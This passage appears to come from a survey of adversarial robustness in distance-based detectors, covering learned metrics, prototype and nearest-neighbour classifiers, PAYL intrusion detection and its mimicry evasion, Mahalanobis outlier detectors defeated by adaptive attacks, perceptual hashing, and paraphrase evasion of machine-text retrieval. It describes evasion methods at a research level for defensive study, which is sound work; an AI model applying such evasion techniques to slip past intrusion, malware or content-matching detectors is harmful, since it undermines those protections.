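When an input doesn't match a stored example, as most don't, irrelevant features can make Euclidean distance a poor choice. Suppose the malicious example is still at (0, 0), the legitimate one is at (4, 4), and only the first feature is related to the class. A malicious input at (1, 4) has squared Euclidean distances of 17 to the malicious example and 9 to the legitimate one, so it passes the detector without any change. If the detector multiplies the second feature's squared difference by 0.01, the squared distances become 1.16 and 9. The detector now flags the input, and the attacker needs an ℓ2 change of 0.98 to evade it.

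Touza (2026), in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, measured how irrelevant features affect accuracy. In an artificial test, one of two features determined the class, and a third feature determined which one. A nearest-neighbour classifier with Euclidean distance classified 91.0% of test inputs correctly. After Touza added eight irrelevant features, its accuracy fell to 58.5%, compared with 58.9% for LMNN and 75.3% for NCA.

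Touza also compared eight fixed and learned distances on thirteen public real-world datasets, choosing the number of neighbours in the same way for each, and found no significant overall difference in accuracy.

### Training a distance to resist attack

A real detector stores many examples, so the attacker may have to cross several boundaries to reach a legitimate example's cell. Her change must be at least as large as the distance to the furthest of these boundaries. Wang and colleagues calculate this distance for each legitimate example and take the smallest, which gives a lower bound on the minimal adversarial perturbation.

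When $K$ neighbours vote, the bound uses the $k$th largest and $k$th smallest figures instead, with $k=(K+1)/2$. This works because the attacker can't win a vote among, for example, 11 neighbours unless at least 6 belong to other classes. The time needed to compute this bound doesn't grow with $K$, unlike the time needed for an exact search.

The training method, adversarially robust metric learning (ARML), uses the single-wall formula to choose $M$. It starts from Euclidean distance and repeatedly adjusts $M$ to increase the formula's average value over the training set. For each training example, it draws $w$ at random from the ten nearest examples of the same class and $v$ from the ten nearest of other classes. It excludes the training example itself, which would always be its own nearest neighbour.

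Wang and colleagues compared ARML with Euclidean distance and four older learning methods on six datasets. The table shows exact error rates with a single neighbour on MNIST and on Splice, a two-class dataset with 60 features.

| Distance | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, ℓ2 changes up to 1 | Splice, no attack | Splice, ℓ2 changes up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.3% | 27.4% | 32.0% | 67.7% |
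| NCA | 2.5% | 45.2% | 13.0% | 40.4% |
| LMNN | 3.2% | 99.9% | 19.0% | 53.3% |
| ITML | 7.3% | 92.8% | 30.6% | 67.9% |
| LFDA | 15.2% | 100% | 26.4% | 60.5% |
| ARML | 2.4% | 22.2% | 13.0% | 37.0% |

On MNIST, LMNN was about as accurate as Euclidean distance without an attack. However, an attacker could change LMNN's decision on almost every image, while changes of the same size left nearly three quarters of images correctly classified under Euclidean distance. NCA made slightly fewer errors than Euclidean distance without an attack, but many more under attack.

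The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods, because Wang and colleagues ran them with a software library's default settings. Two of them, information-theoretic metric learning (ITML) and local Fisher discriminant analysis (LFDA), did worse than Euclidean distance on MNIST even without an attack, which suggests better tuning might have helped.

On Splice, NCA, LMNN and LFDA beat Euclidean distance at every size of change tested. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Euclidean distance's poor accuracy on unaltered inputs, 32% of which it gets wrong without any change by an attacker. But that can't be the whole explanation, because changes of up to 0.2 could also make each detector misclassify many of the inputs it initially got right: 52% with Euclidean distance and 31% with NCA. Irrelevant features would explain both the initial errors and the small margins on the remaining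 inputs.

ARML had the lowest error under attack on all six datasets when classification used only the nearest neighbour, but its advantage over Euclidean distance was often small. On MNIST with changes of up to 2, its error was 75.7%, compared with 78.8% for Euclidean distance. Its main benefit was that it matched or nearly matched the best older methods' accuracy on unaltered inputs while keeping the robustness of Euclidean distance.

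Results for a vote among 11 neighbours are less certain, because computing the exact smallest change that causes an error is not feasible. For changes of up to 1 on MNIST, the proofs and an attack that uses only the predicted labels put the error between 10.4% and 36.0% for Euclidean distance and between 12.0% and 52.8% for NCA. These ranges overlap, so either could be more robust. LMNN's range was 33.6% to 100%, so it was probably worse than Euclidean distance here too.

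All these bounds assume that $M$ is the same everywhere. Touza's own method lets the weights vary from one region to another, so an attacker who moves an input also changes the distance that the detector applies to it. Touza proves that a nearest-neighbour decision can't change while

$$2\kappa\,\|\delta\|_2 < d_{\text{other}}-d_{\text{own}},$$

where the right-hand side is the gap between the distances to the nearest examples of the other classes and of the predicted class. The constant $\kappa$ depends on how large the weights can be and how quickly they can change. With Touza's default settings it can be huge. If all inputs lie within 5 units of the origin and the setting that controls how gradually the weights change is 10, $\kappa$ is about 12,000, so a gap of 1 guarantees only a radius of 0.00004. The true minimum may be far larger, but Touza tested the method with random noise rather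 than attacks, so the experiments don't settle how large it is.

### Prototypes with a learned matrix

Learning the matrix had a similar effect on prototype classifiers. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, compared three versions of a method called generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ). Its training adjusts the prototypes to reduce

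$$\frac{d_{\text{own}}^2-d_{\text{other}}^2}{d_{\text{own}}^2+d_{\text{other}}^2}$$

for each training example, where the two distances are to the nearest prototype of its own class and of any other class. The result lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the classification is correct.

The plain version uses Euclidean distance. The matrix version learns a Mahalanobis distance by learning a matrix $\Omega$ that transforms inputs and prototypes before the Euclidean distance between them is computed. The tangent version replaces each prototype point with a flat surface that extends in 12 learned directions, and uses the Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest point on that surface. A prototype for the digit 7 might then cover sevens with different slants.

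They attacked all three on MNIST with nine methods. For each image, they recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found, or zero if the classifier already got the image wrong. The table gives the medians.

| | Plain | Learned matrix | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One prototype per class** | | | |
| Accuracy without attack | 83% | 88% | 95% |
| Median ℓ2 change | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
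| **Larger models** | | | |
| Prototypes per class | 128 | 49 | 10 |
| Accuracy without attack | 95% | 93% | 97% |
| Median ℓ2 change | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Median ℓ∞ change | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Median number of pixels changed | 32 | 6 | 35 |

Saralajew and colleagues gave each of the larger models about a million adjustable values, so the models have different numbers of prototypes. That difference can't explain the matrix version's weakness, which is just as clear with one prototype per class. There, the matrix version was more accurate than the plain one, but a change only a third as large was enough to fool it. The medians come from attacks, so the true minimum changes may be smaller for all three. An ordinary neural network reached 99% accuracy with a median ℓ2 change of 1.5.

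Saralajew and colleagues suggest two related explanations. Training widens the gap between classes after multiplication by $\Omega$, which doesn't guarantee a wide gap between the images themselves. The matrix also tends to flatten directions in which a class varies. Flattening them all would bring $d_{\text{own}}$ close to zero and the training score close to −1, even if the classes differ very little in the remaining directions. The attacker can then concentrate her changes on those remaining directions.

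The tangent version also ignores some directions, since moving an input parallel to a prototype's surface doesn't change its distance to that surface. But it never magnifies movement in the directions it keeps. If an input moves by 1, its distance to any flat surface changes by at most 1, so the half-difference bound for nearest-neighbour detectors still holds. With a learned matrix $\Omega$, the distance can change by as much as $\Omega$ stretches the movement.

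### Carrying a radius through a neural network

Neural networks can also stretch distances. Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are in content, so a defender may first use a network to compute an embedding, a list of numbers meant to place similar images close together. A prototype or nearest-neighbour classifier then works with distances between embeddings. The classifier may have a certified radius in the embedding space, but that radius alone does not protect the original image, because a tiny change in pixels might move the embedding a long way.

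Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, give a rule that connects the two. Let $\phi(x)$ be the embedding of an input $x$, and suppose that

1. every point within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $\phi(x)$ gets the same label as $\phi(x)$, and
2. for every input $y$, $\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2\le L\,\|x-y\|_2$.

Then no change to $x$ of ℓ2 size $\varepsilon/L$ or less can alter its label.

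If $y$ is within $\varepsilon/L$ of $x$, then by the second condition its embedding is within $L\cdot\varepsilon/L=\varepsilon$ of $\phi(x)$, so by the first condition $y$ gets the same label as $x$. This proof works for any pair of metrics, one on inputs and one on embeddings, as long as the second condition uses the same pair.

The number $L$ limits how much the network can stretch distances from $x$. A Lipschitz constant for the whole network limits every distance this way, so it can always serve as $L$. If, in the embedding, the nearest prototype of the right class is at distance 1 and the nearest prototype of another class is at distance 5, the half-difference bound gives a radius of 2 in the embedding. With $L=10$, the guaranteed radius for the input is 0.2.

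The rule also applies to the learned distance in the first example, which is Euclidean distance after multiplying the second feature by 10. This multiplication stretches distances by at most a factor of 10. The half-difference bound for the stretched features is $\sqrt{116}/2$, or 5.39. Dividing it by 10 gives a guarantee of 0.54 for the original input, slightly less than the exact minimum of 0.58.

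Making $L$ smaller doesn't necessarily help. Dividing every embedding by 10 divides both $L$ and $\varepsilon$ by 10, which leaves the guarantee unchanged. A network that gives every input the same embedding has a Lipschitz constant of zero and can't tell any classes apart. The defender needs a network that stretches differences between classes much more than it stretches an attacker's changes. The defender also needs to know $L$, but computing a network's smallest Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with two layers.

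Khan and colleagues therefore encourage a low $L$ during training without calculating it. For each training image $x_i$, they add random noise to get a neighbour $y_i$ and penalise the network by

$$\max\big(0,\;\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(y_i)\|_2^2-L^2\|x_i-y_i\|_2^2\big).$$

They set $L$ to 0.032. After training, they froze the network and fitted three classifiers to its embeddings: a linear layer, a linear SVM and a prototype classifier with one prototype per class. They compared these with the same classifiers on networks trained without the penalty, using MNIST, the CIFAR-10 photographs and Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

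The clearest gain was on MNIST. One test used projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient within a limit on the change, like the attack of Biggio and colleagues. With ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.2, the prototype classifier on the penalised network got 52.9% of images right, while all the classifiers on unpenalised networks were close to zero. The prototype classifiers had more mixed results against Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which looks for the smallest successful change.

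| Dataset | Accuracy without attack, before and after adding the penalty | Mean ℓ2 change found, before and after | Sampled pairs stretched by more than 0.032 after training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8%, 98.1% | 1.57, 2.93 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2%, 76.5% | 0.194, 0.194 | 95% |
| Imagenette | 76.4%, 67.2% | 0.387, 0.414 | 55% |

The penalty nearly doubled the change required on MNIST but made no difference on CIFAR-10, and the small gain on Imagenette was within the variation between runs. A heavier penalty enforces the limit better but lowers accuracy. On Imagenette, making it ten times heavier cut the share of overstretched pairs to 13% and accuracy to 30.7%.

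The last column also shows why the results are empirical rather than certified. The rule requires the limit to hold for every change within the radius, and the networks exceeded it on many of the random changes that Khan and colleagues sampled. Even if the limit had held for every sampled change, that would prove little, because an attacker looks for the direction that the network stretches most. For example, a function that preserves changes in one of 784 directions and removes those in the other 783 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it shrinks random changes to about 0.03 of their original length on average. The penalised MNIST network's average was 0.028, which doesn't rule out a Lipschitz constant of 1 or more.

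The PGD results don't test the guarantee directly either, because PGD limited the ℓ∞ norm of the changes, while the rule was applied with ℓ2. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.2 gives an ℓ2 length of 5.6. An ℓ2 guarantee that covered changes of this length would be false for a typical MNIST image, since the other attack succeeded with an average length of 2.93.

Khan and colleagues also acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower their figures. They started each attack from only one random point and did not use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They cite a study in which AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 defences. In their early tests, they mistakenly gave the attack a gradient that included the Lipschitz penalty, which works against large movements in the embedding. This mistake made the classifier seem much more robust than it was.

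### Nearest neighbours in every layer

A network computes an embedding of its input at each layer, and a defender can check whether these embeddings indicate the same class. Papernot and McDaniel proposed this check in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018). For each layer, their method finds the $k$ training examples whose embeddings are closest to the input's. It then counts these neighbours' labels across all layers to choose a class.

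The method also gives each prediction a credibility score. It counts the neighbours from other classes and compares this count with the counts for a separate set of ordinary examples. Credibility is low if nearly all the ordinary examples had fewer such neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel hoped that adversarial inputs would have low credibility, so that a detector could reject them.

One test of this defence used an attacker who knew about it and tried to make the input's first-layer embedding match that of one image from another class. She rarely succeeded. But this attack is harder than it needs to be, because she only needs the input to have enough neighbours from the wrong class, not to match a particular image.

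Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, attacked deep k-nearest neighbours by using a smooth approximation of its votes. A training example gets a vote if it is among the $k$ nearest, which means its distance from the input is below some threshold $\eta$. The vote jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so it provides no useful gradient for gradient descent. They replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, chose a set of nearby training examples from the wrong class, and used gradient descent to change the input so that these examples would get votes in all layers at once. *AdvKnn* (2019) also attacks deep k-nearest neighbours with approximate gradients, which it gets from a neural-network block that estimates how the neighbours are distributed.

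On MNIST, with $k=75$, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly. With ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.2, the older attack reduced accuracy only to 88.9%. The new attack reduced it to 17.4% under the same limit, and to zero when changes of up to 0.3 were allowed.

Most of the altered images still had credibility scores below 0.1, while about 55% of unaltered images scored above 0.9. But rejecting everything below 0.1 reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 91.2%, which is poor for MNIST. It also failed to reject 28% of the altered images at a perturbation size of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3, even though the attack was not designed to achieve high credibility.

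Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, showed that their first attack had also made these classifiers look more robust than they are. An input's nearest neighbours change as it moves, but the first attack kept the original threshold and training examples throughout. The new attack updates both every few steps. It also starts from several places, including nearby images of other classes, which makes it less likely to get stuck.

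For an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier with $k=1$ that tells the digits 3 and 5 apart, an exact search found that the smallest ℓ2 change needed to fool it averaged 2.48. The new attack found changes averaging 2.75, compared with 3.43 for the old one. The exact search took about 30 hours and the new attack took 5 minutes. With $k=5$, the new attack also found smaller changes than the approximate search of Yang and colleagues, averaging 3.09 against 3.25.

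The next table gives the average ℓ2 change that each attack needed on all ten digits.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours on pixels, $k=5$ | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Nearest neighbours in one late layer | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, adversarially trained network | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
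| One late layer, adversarially trained network | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 |

Comparing embeddings instead of pixels made the classifier more accurate but easier to evade. The last two rows of the table use networks trained on adversarial examples, which restored the lost robustness. But evading that kind of network on its own took even larger changes, 2.83 on average, so adding a nearest-neighbour vote seems to have weakened it. Evading an ordinary network on its own took changes of 1.40. The 2.83 and 1.40 figures come from Carlini and Wagner's attack, so small differences from the table may reflect the attacks rather than the classifiers.

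Attacks still needed larger changes to achieve high credibility. When Sitawarin and Wagner required at least about 98% of the neighbours to come from the wrong class, the average change rose from 1.75 to 3.39. Requiring all of them raised it to 4.03. These changes were clearly visible and made the digits look partly like the other class. Sitawarin and Wagner consider the credibility score promising for MNIST but warn that a better attack might find smaller changes.

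### Cosine or Euclidean distance between embeddings

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors compares embeddings by cosine, while many prototype classifiers use Euclidean distance. If every embedding has length 1, the choice makes no difference to which neighbours are nearest, because

$$\|u-v\|_2^2=2-2\cos(u,v).$$

The most similar embedding by cosine is then also the closest by Euclidean distance.

If embeddings vary in length, either measure can be harder to evade. Suppose a detector stores one malicious and one legitimate embedding, and the attacker's input starts at the malicious one. The last two columns show the Euclidean distance she must move it to reach the boundary.

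| Malicious embedding | Legitimate embedding | Detector uses Euclidean distance | Detector uses cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (0, 1) | 5.02 | 7.07 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 10) | 5.02 | 0.71 |

Under cosine, the attacker has to turn the embedding through 45 degrees in both cases, which takes a much smaller movement when the embedding is short. The composition rule leads to the same conclusion, because rescaling an embedding to length 1 multiplies small sideways movements by one divided by its original length. An embedding of length 0.1 becomes ten times as sensitive to them. A defender who uses cosine should therefore check how short the embeddings can get and whether an attacker can shorten them.

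Sitawarin and Wagner's experiments don't show whether Euclidean or cosine distance is more robust in practice. Their pixel classifier used Euclidean distance and their Deep k-Nearest Neighbors used cosine, but the two classifiers also differed in what they compared. The 2019 attack was also designed for cosine distance, and its S-shaped curve works poorly over the much larger range of Euclidean distances. This may partly explain why the improved attack lowered the figure for the pixel classifier by a third but the figure for Deep k-Nearest Neighbors by only an eighth. A fair test would use the same network and stored examples for both measures, and an attack adapted to each.

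## Anomaly detectors and matching against known content

Nearest-neighbour and prototype detectors store examples of both classes, but many detectors store only one kind. An anomaly detector keeps a profile of ordinary inputs and flags anything too far from it, so an attacker has to move an input closer to that profile. A matching system keeps a record of known banned content, such as malware or illegal images, and flags anything too close to it, so an attacker has to move an input further from that record.

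This reversal changes which distances are safe to use. Write $q$ for the reference, $t$ for the threshold and $S$ for all the inputs that would serve the attacker equally well, such as every version of a program that does the same damage. To stop all of them, an anomaly detector needs

$$\min_{x\in S} d(x,q)>t,$$

while a matching system needs

$$\max_{x\in S} d(x,q)\le t.$$

An attacker can defeat an anomaly detector with one useful input close to the profile of normal inputs, and a matching system with one useful input far from the stored content. If the distance ignores some property of the input, such as word order, the smallest distance the attacker can achieve from the profile and the largest from the stored content can only fall or stay the same. This weakens an anomaly detector, because harmful inputs may now look ordinary, but it helps a matching system, because reordering the words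 no longer moves an input away from the stored content. A distance that reacts strongly to small details helps the anomaly detector and weakens the matching system.

Adding references also makes an anomaly detector easier to evade, because the attacker only has to come close to one profile of ordinary traffic, but it makes content matching harder to evade, because she has to get away from every banned file on record.

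An attacker needs to know roughly where the profile is to evade an anomaly detector, but she can move a copy of a banned file away from the original with a random change. Suppose the anomaly detector and the matcher for banned files both use Euclidean distance on 256 features. A random change of length 1 moves an exact copy of a banned file from distance 0 to distance 1. The same kind of change moves an input at distance 10 from the anomaly profile to about 10.05, which is slightly further away, because a random direction in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the profile.

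### A profile of byte frequencies

Wang and Stolfo relied on attackers not having this knowledge when they designed PAYL, a detector for attacks on computer networks, which they described in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2004). PAYL counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a network packet's payload, which is the content without the addressing information, and compares these frequencies with a profile of normal traffic. It uses a separate profile for each type of service and payload length, because web requests look different from email, and long payloads more often contain pictures or programs.

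A profile consists of the mean frequency $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each byte value. For a payload with frequencies $x_i$, the distance is

$$d(x,\mu)=\sum_{i=1}^{256}\frac{|x_i-\mu_i|}{\sigma_i+\alpha}.$$

Wang and Stolfo call this a simplified Mahalanobis distance. They treat the byte values as independent and, to save time, leave out the squares and the square root. The result is a weighted ℓ1 distance. The constant $\alpha$, which they set to 0.001, prevents division by zero when a byte value never occurred in training.

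Suppose a byte value normally makes up 5% of a payload, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. If its share rises to 9%, it adds 0.04/0.020 = 2 to the distance. A byte value that never occurred in training adds 40 if it makes up 4% of the payload. PAYL is therefore good at detecting program code where people normally send text. A threshold of 256 allows byte values to average about one standard deviation from their means.

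Wang and Stolfo tested PAYL on simulated network traffic recorded in 1999 for comparing such detectors. They trained it on 12 days without attacks and tested it on two weeks that contained 97 attacks visible in the payloads. It detected 57 of them with thresholds that kept false alarms below 1% for each service. It did well on web requests and file transfers but worse on email, where normal content varies more. For example, it had difficulty detecting a forged email that sent the reader to a malicious website with an ordinary-looking address.

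A profile can also go out of date. In a second test, Wang and Stolfo trained PAYL on August traffic to a Columbia University web server, and it flagged 1.3% of the packets recorded in September 2003. When they trained it on the September traffic, it flagged 0.09%. They attribute the difference to PDF files, which people uploaded in September, when students were applying, but not in August. PAYL can adapt to such changes by continuing to train on new traffic, but this could let an attacker's traffic influence the profile.

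Wang and Stolfo considered PAYL resistant to mimicry because an attacker would have to watch the victim's traffic "for a long period of time" and then work out how to imitate it. Two years later, *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, by Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, showed that they had been too optimistic. The attacker in that paper controls a computer that already communicates with the target. She knows that PAYL is in use and how it learns, but not its exact threshold. For a given packet length, her estimate of PAYL's profile of normal traffic settled after 8 to 14 normal packets.

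They then disguised a real attack so that its byte frequencies matched the attacker's estimate, and PAYL let it through. A stricter threshold mainly forced her to spread the attack over more packets. The table gives the number of 730-byte packets she needed, both for PAYL and for a version of it that counts pairs of neighbouring bytes.

| Normal packets flagged | Attack packets needed, single bytes | Attack packets needed, byte pairs |
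|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 5 |
| 1% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 2 |

Even a detector that flagged a tenth of all normal packets would have missed the attack. Attacks disguised with an older tool were far easier to detect. For packets of this length, PAYL caught all of them even with a threshold of 652, well above the single-byte thresholds in the table, which range from 64 to 245.

The attack succeeds because a frequency profile discards the order of the bytes, which carries most of a message's meaning. "Send 10 to Ann, 90 to Bob" and "Send 90 to Ann, 10 to Bob" have the same byte counts, so they are the same distance from every profile. They also contain the same pairs of neighbouring bytes, so counting pairs doesn't distinguish them either.

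Counting byte pairs generally makes imitation harder, but normal traffic also varies more when measured this way. To flag only 1% of normal 1,460-byte packets, the threshold had to be 531 for pairs and 82 for single bytes. Fogla and colleagues conclude that counting pairs is only marginally better at catching attacks.

They suggest combining several models based on independent features, or using detectors that analyze the syntax and meaning of the traffic, although these are slower. They also propose counting pairs of bytes separated by a distance that the defender chooses at random and keeps secret, so the attacker would have to guess which statistics to imitate. Their preliminary experiments suggested that such a detector can model normal traffic accurately, but they left a full analysis for later.

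### Distance from ordinary images

Similar detectors for images measure distance between the features a neural network computes. Their usual task is out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. A network trained to recognise animals and vehicles will still assign one of those classes to a photograph of a house number, often with high confidence.

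Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed using the Mahalanobis distance for this. If $f(x)$ is the list of features for an image $x$, they compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the features for each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the variation within classes. The detector flags $x$ if the squared distance to the nearest class mean,

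$$\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c),$$

is too large. This is the original Mahalanobis distance, not one learned to separate the classes.

Two additions improve the score. The first changes each image slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class mean, which helps separate ordinary images from outliers. The second combines the distances from several layers of the network. The table shows results for a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with pictures of house numbers as the outliers. Each detector accepts 95% of ordinary images.

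| Score | Outliers rejected |
|---|---|
| Network's own confidence | 32.5% |
| ODIN, an improved confidence score | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer only | 54.5% |
| With the change to each image | 92.3% |
| With several layers | 91.5% |
| With both additions | 96.4% |

The distance alone did worse than ODIN, so the additions account for much of the success. Lee and colleagues also tuned these detectors on 1,000 images from the same set of outliers used for the test. When they tuned on adversarial images instead, results were sometimes much worse. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the share of house-number images rejected fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. Tuning on adversarial images is closer to the situation of a defender who doesn't know what outliers to expect.

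It isn't obvious why the Mahalanobis distance works, since the network isn't trained to produce features that cluster this way. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version without separate classes performed about as well, and concluded that the score doesn't depend on how confident the network is in its classification.

More recent tests on larger photographs show that the distance is unreliable for some networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared detectors on 44 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured how many outliers each detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary images.

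| Score | Outliers accepted, average over 44 networks |
|---|---|
| Network's own confidence | 52.7% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, features rescaled to length 1 | 34.9% |

Müller and Hein trace the problem to the length (Euclidean norm) of the feature lists. Suppose a class mean is at (10, 0) and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so that the Mahalanobis distance equals the Euclidean distance. An outlier at (0, 1) is at distance 10.05 and one at (0, 20) is at distance 22.4, although both point in the same direction. The detector is more likely to accept the shorter one. Plain images, such as a single block of colour, tend to produce short feature lists. In 17 tests with simple artificial images, the Mahalanobis distance failed 5, 10 and 14 times on three networks. Rescaling every feature list to length 1 eliminated these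 failures.

The improved score still accepts more than a third of outliers on average, though with the best network it accepts only 17.7%. These outliers occur naturally and were not altered to evade detection. Rescaling has the same weakness with short feature lists as cosine has with short embeddings.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Lee and colleagues also used their score to detect adversarial images. They report the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random ordinary image as more normal than a random adversarial one, so guessing gives 50%. For images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack on a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 95.8%, compared with 82.2% for the best earlier method. But that attack is designed only to fool the classifier, so it doesn't try to keep the images close to the class means.

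A year earlier, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had shown in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that such tests reveal little. They attacked ten published detectors in white-box and gray-box settings, and also with an attacker unaware of the detector, and found that every detector could be defeated.

One of the ten detectors used the features from a network's last hidden layer to estimate how densely training examples of the predicted class lie around an input, and flagged inputs in sparse regions. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against an attacker who knew nothing about it, because 80% of the adversarial images lay in denser regions than their originals. On MNIST, it detected that attacker's images. An attacker who knew about the detector could still evade it by adding a penalty for low density to her objective, but this raised the average ℓ2 size of her changes from 2.05 to 3.81, which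 people could begin to notice. She did equally well when she estimated the density from the 5% of the training data that the defender hadn't used.

Another of the ten detectors looked for images on which the network's answer changed when parts of the network were randomly switched off. It still caught Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for it 60% of the time, because the attack's objective was poorly scaled and gradient descent could not minimise it well. They defeated the detector with a different objective.

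Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, similarly tested a Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 photographs altered until they look like coloured noise, though the network still gives the original class with nearly full confidence. In a trial with five people, participants recognised only 8% of the most heavily altered images. Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of them.

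The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of the altered images, at a threshold that also flagged 5% of ordinary images. Borji then added the detector's distance to the quantity that the attack minimises, much as Biggio and colleagues added a density term in their attack on PDF detectors. The detector then flagged none of the altered images. The network kept the original class for at least 99% of them, and the changes were as large as before. A second detector, fitted to different data, also flagged none, so the attacker doesn't need the exact profile that the detector uses.

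The network reduces 3,072 pixel values to far fewer features, so a picture can change in a great many ways while its features stay close to normal. The detector's distance does not reflect any of these changes, just as PAYL's does not reflect the order of bytes. The result also depends on the network's design. With a vision transformer instead, the Mahalanobis detector caught only 43% to 50% of the images, even when the attack was not designed to evade it.

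Training on adversarial inputs can make an outlier detector more resistant to attack. *RODEO* (2025) trained detectors with synthetic outliers, with and without adversarial training, and tested them against attacks using 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent. The table gives their AUROC.

| Ordinary images | Standard training, no attack | Standard training, under attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
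|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 0% | 87.4% | 70.2% |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 0% | 99.4% | 94.6% |
| Head CT scans | 96.1% | 0% | 87.3% | 68.6% |

An AUROC of 0% means that the attack completely reversed the ranking. Adversarial training prevented this, with some loss of accuracy on two of the three datasets. It helped much less on MVTec-AD, a set of images for finding defects in manufactured goods, where the AUROC under attack was 14.9%.

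Researchers still use the Mahalanobis distance as a baseline. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared it with a method for medical images that checks how the network's output responds to added noise. On all three networks tested, the Mahalanobis detector was less accurate and raised more false alarms. It handled typical white-box attacks well, but the paper describes it as vulnerable to attackers who adapt to its features. The noise method relies on the difficulty of making an attack that survives noise.

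### Codes for files and images

A matching system could compare files by cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. It would almost never raise a false alarm, but any change to a file would get it past the system. Similarity digests are designed to give similar files similar codes. One design cuts a file into pieces at points that depend on its content and computes a character for each piece, so an edit in one place leaves most of the code unchanged. Another counts short byte sequences throughout the file. Perceptual hashes are the equivalent for images, designed to give a picture nearly the same code after someone resizes or compresses it.

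A simple perceptual hash shrinks an image to an 8 by 8 greyscale grid and records one bit for each of the 64 cells, showing whether the cell is brighter than average. The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ. The system reports a match if this distance is at or below a threshold.

The threshold sets the balance between missed copies and false alarms. Suppose the system stores a million codes, and each bit in the codes of two unrelated images matches independently with a probability of 50%. Suppose also that ordinary compression flips each bit of a copy's code with a probability of 5%.

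| Threshold | Compressed copies missed | False alarms per million unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 10% | 0.5 |
| 10 bits | 0.03% | 9,900 |
| 15 bits | less than 0.0001% | nearly all |

The false alarms rise so steeply because each new image has a million chances to match. Longer codes reduce the chance that two unrelated codes match, from about $10^{-8}$ to about $10^{-30}$ with 256 bits and a threshold of 40, the same proportion as 10 out of 64. Real images share patterns, such as a bright sky above darker ground, so a real system would raise more false alarms than this calculation suggests.

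The missed copies in the table come from ordinary compression. Someone who deliberately alters an image to evade detection will choose changes that affect the code more than the picture, so the average effect of compression is a poor guide to how much such changes can alter the code. Raising the threshold makes evasion harder but quickly produces too many false alarms. A defender therefore needs a code that changes little under any alteration that leaves the picture recognisable, and must test it against deliberate alterations.

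An attacker can also do the opposite and alter a harmless image so that the system reports it as banned. The altered image's code has to be close to a stored code, so the task resembles evading an anomaly detector. A loose threshold makes the attack easier.

### Matching machine-written text by meaning

Detectors of machine-written text can look for anomalies or match against known content. Some measure word statistics, such as how predictable each word is to a language model, since text from such models tends to be more predictable than human writing. Paraphrasing can change these statistics even if the meaning stays the same. A company that runs a language model can instead store everything the model writes and check whether a new text means the same as any stored text.

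This only works if the distance depends on meaning rather than wording. For example, if the stored text is "The meeting moved to Friday because the room was taken", its cosine similarity in word counts to the paraphrase "As the room was unavailable, they held the meeting on Friday instead" is 0.62. Its similarity to "The meeting moved to Monday because the room was free", which has a different meaning, is 0.83. A retrieval system therefore compares embeddings from a network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. A paraphrase should then stay near the original, but how near depends on the network, and an attacker can look for paraphrases that the network places far from the original.

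Some limits of retrieval don't depend on the choice of distance. Retrieval can't recognise text from a model whose output nobody stored. As with image codes, a larger store gives each new text more chances to match by accident, especially if the text is short or says something many people write.

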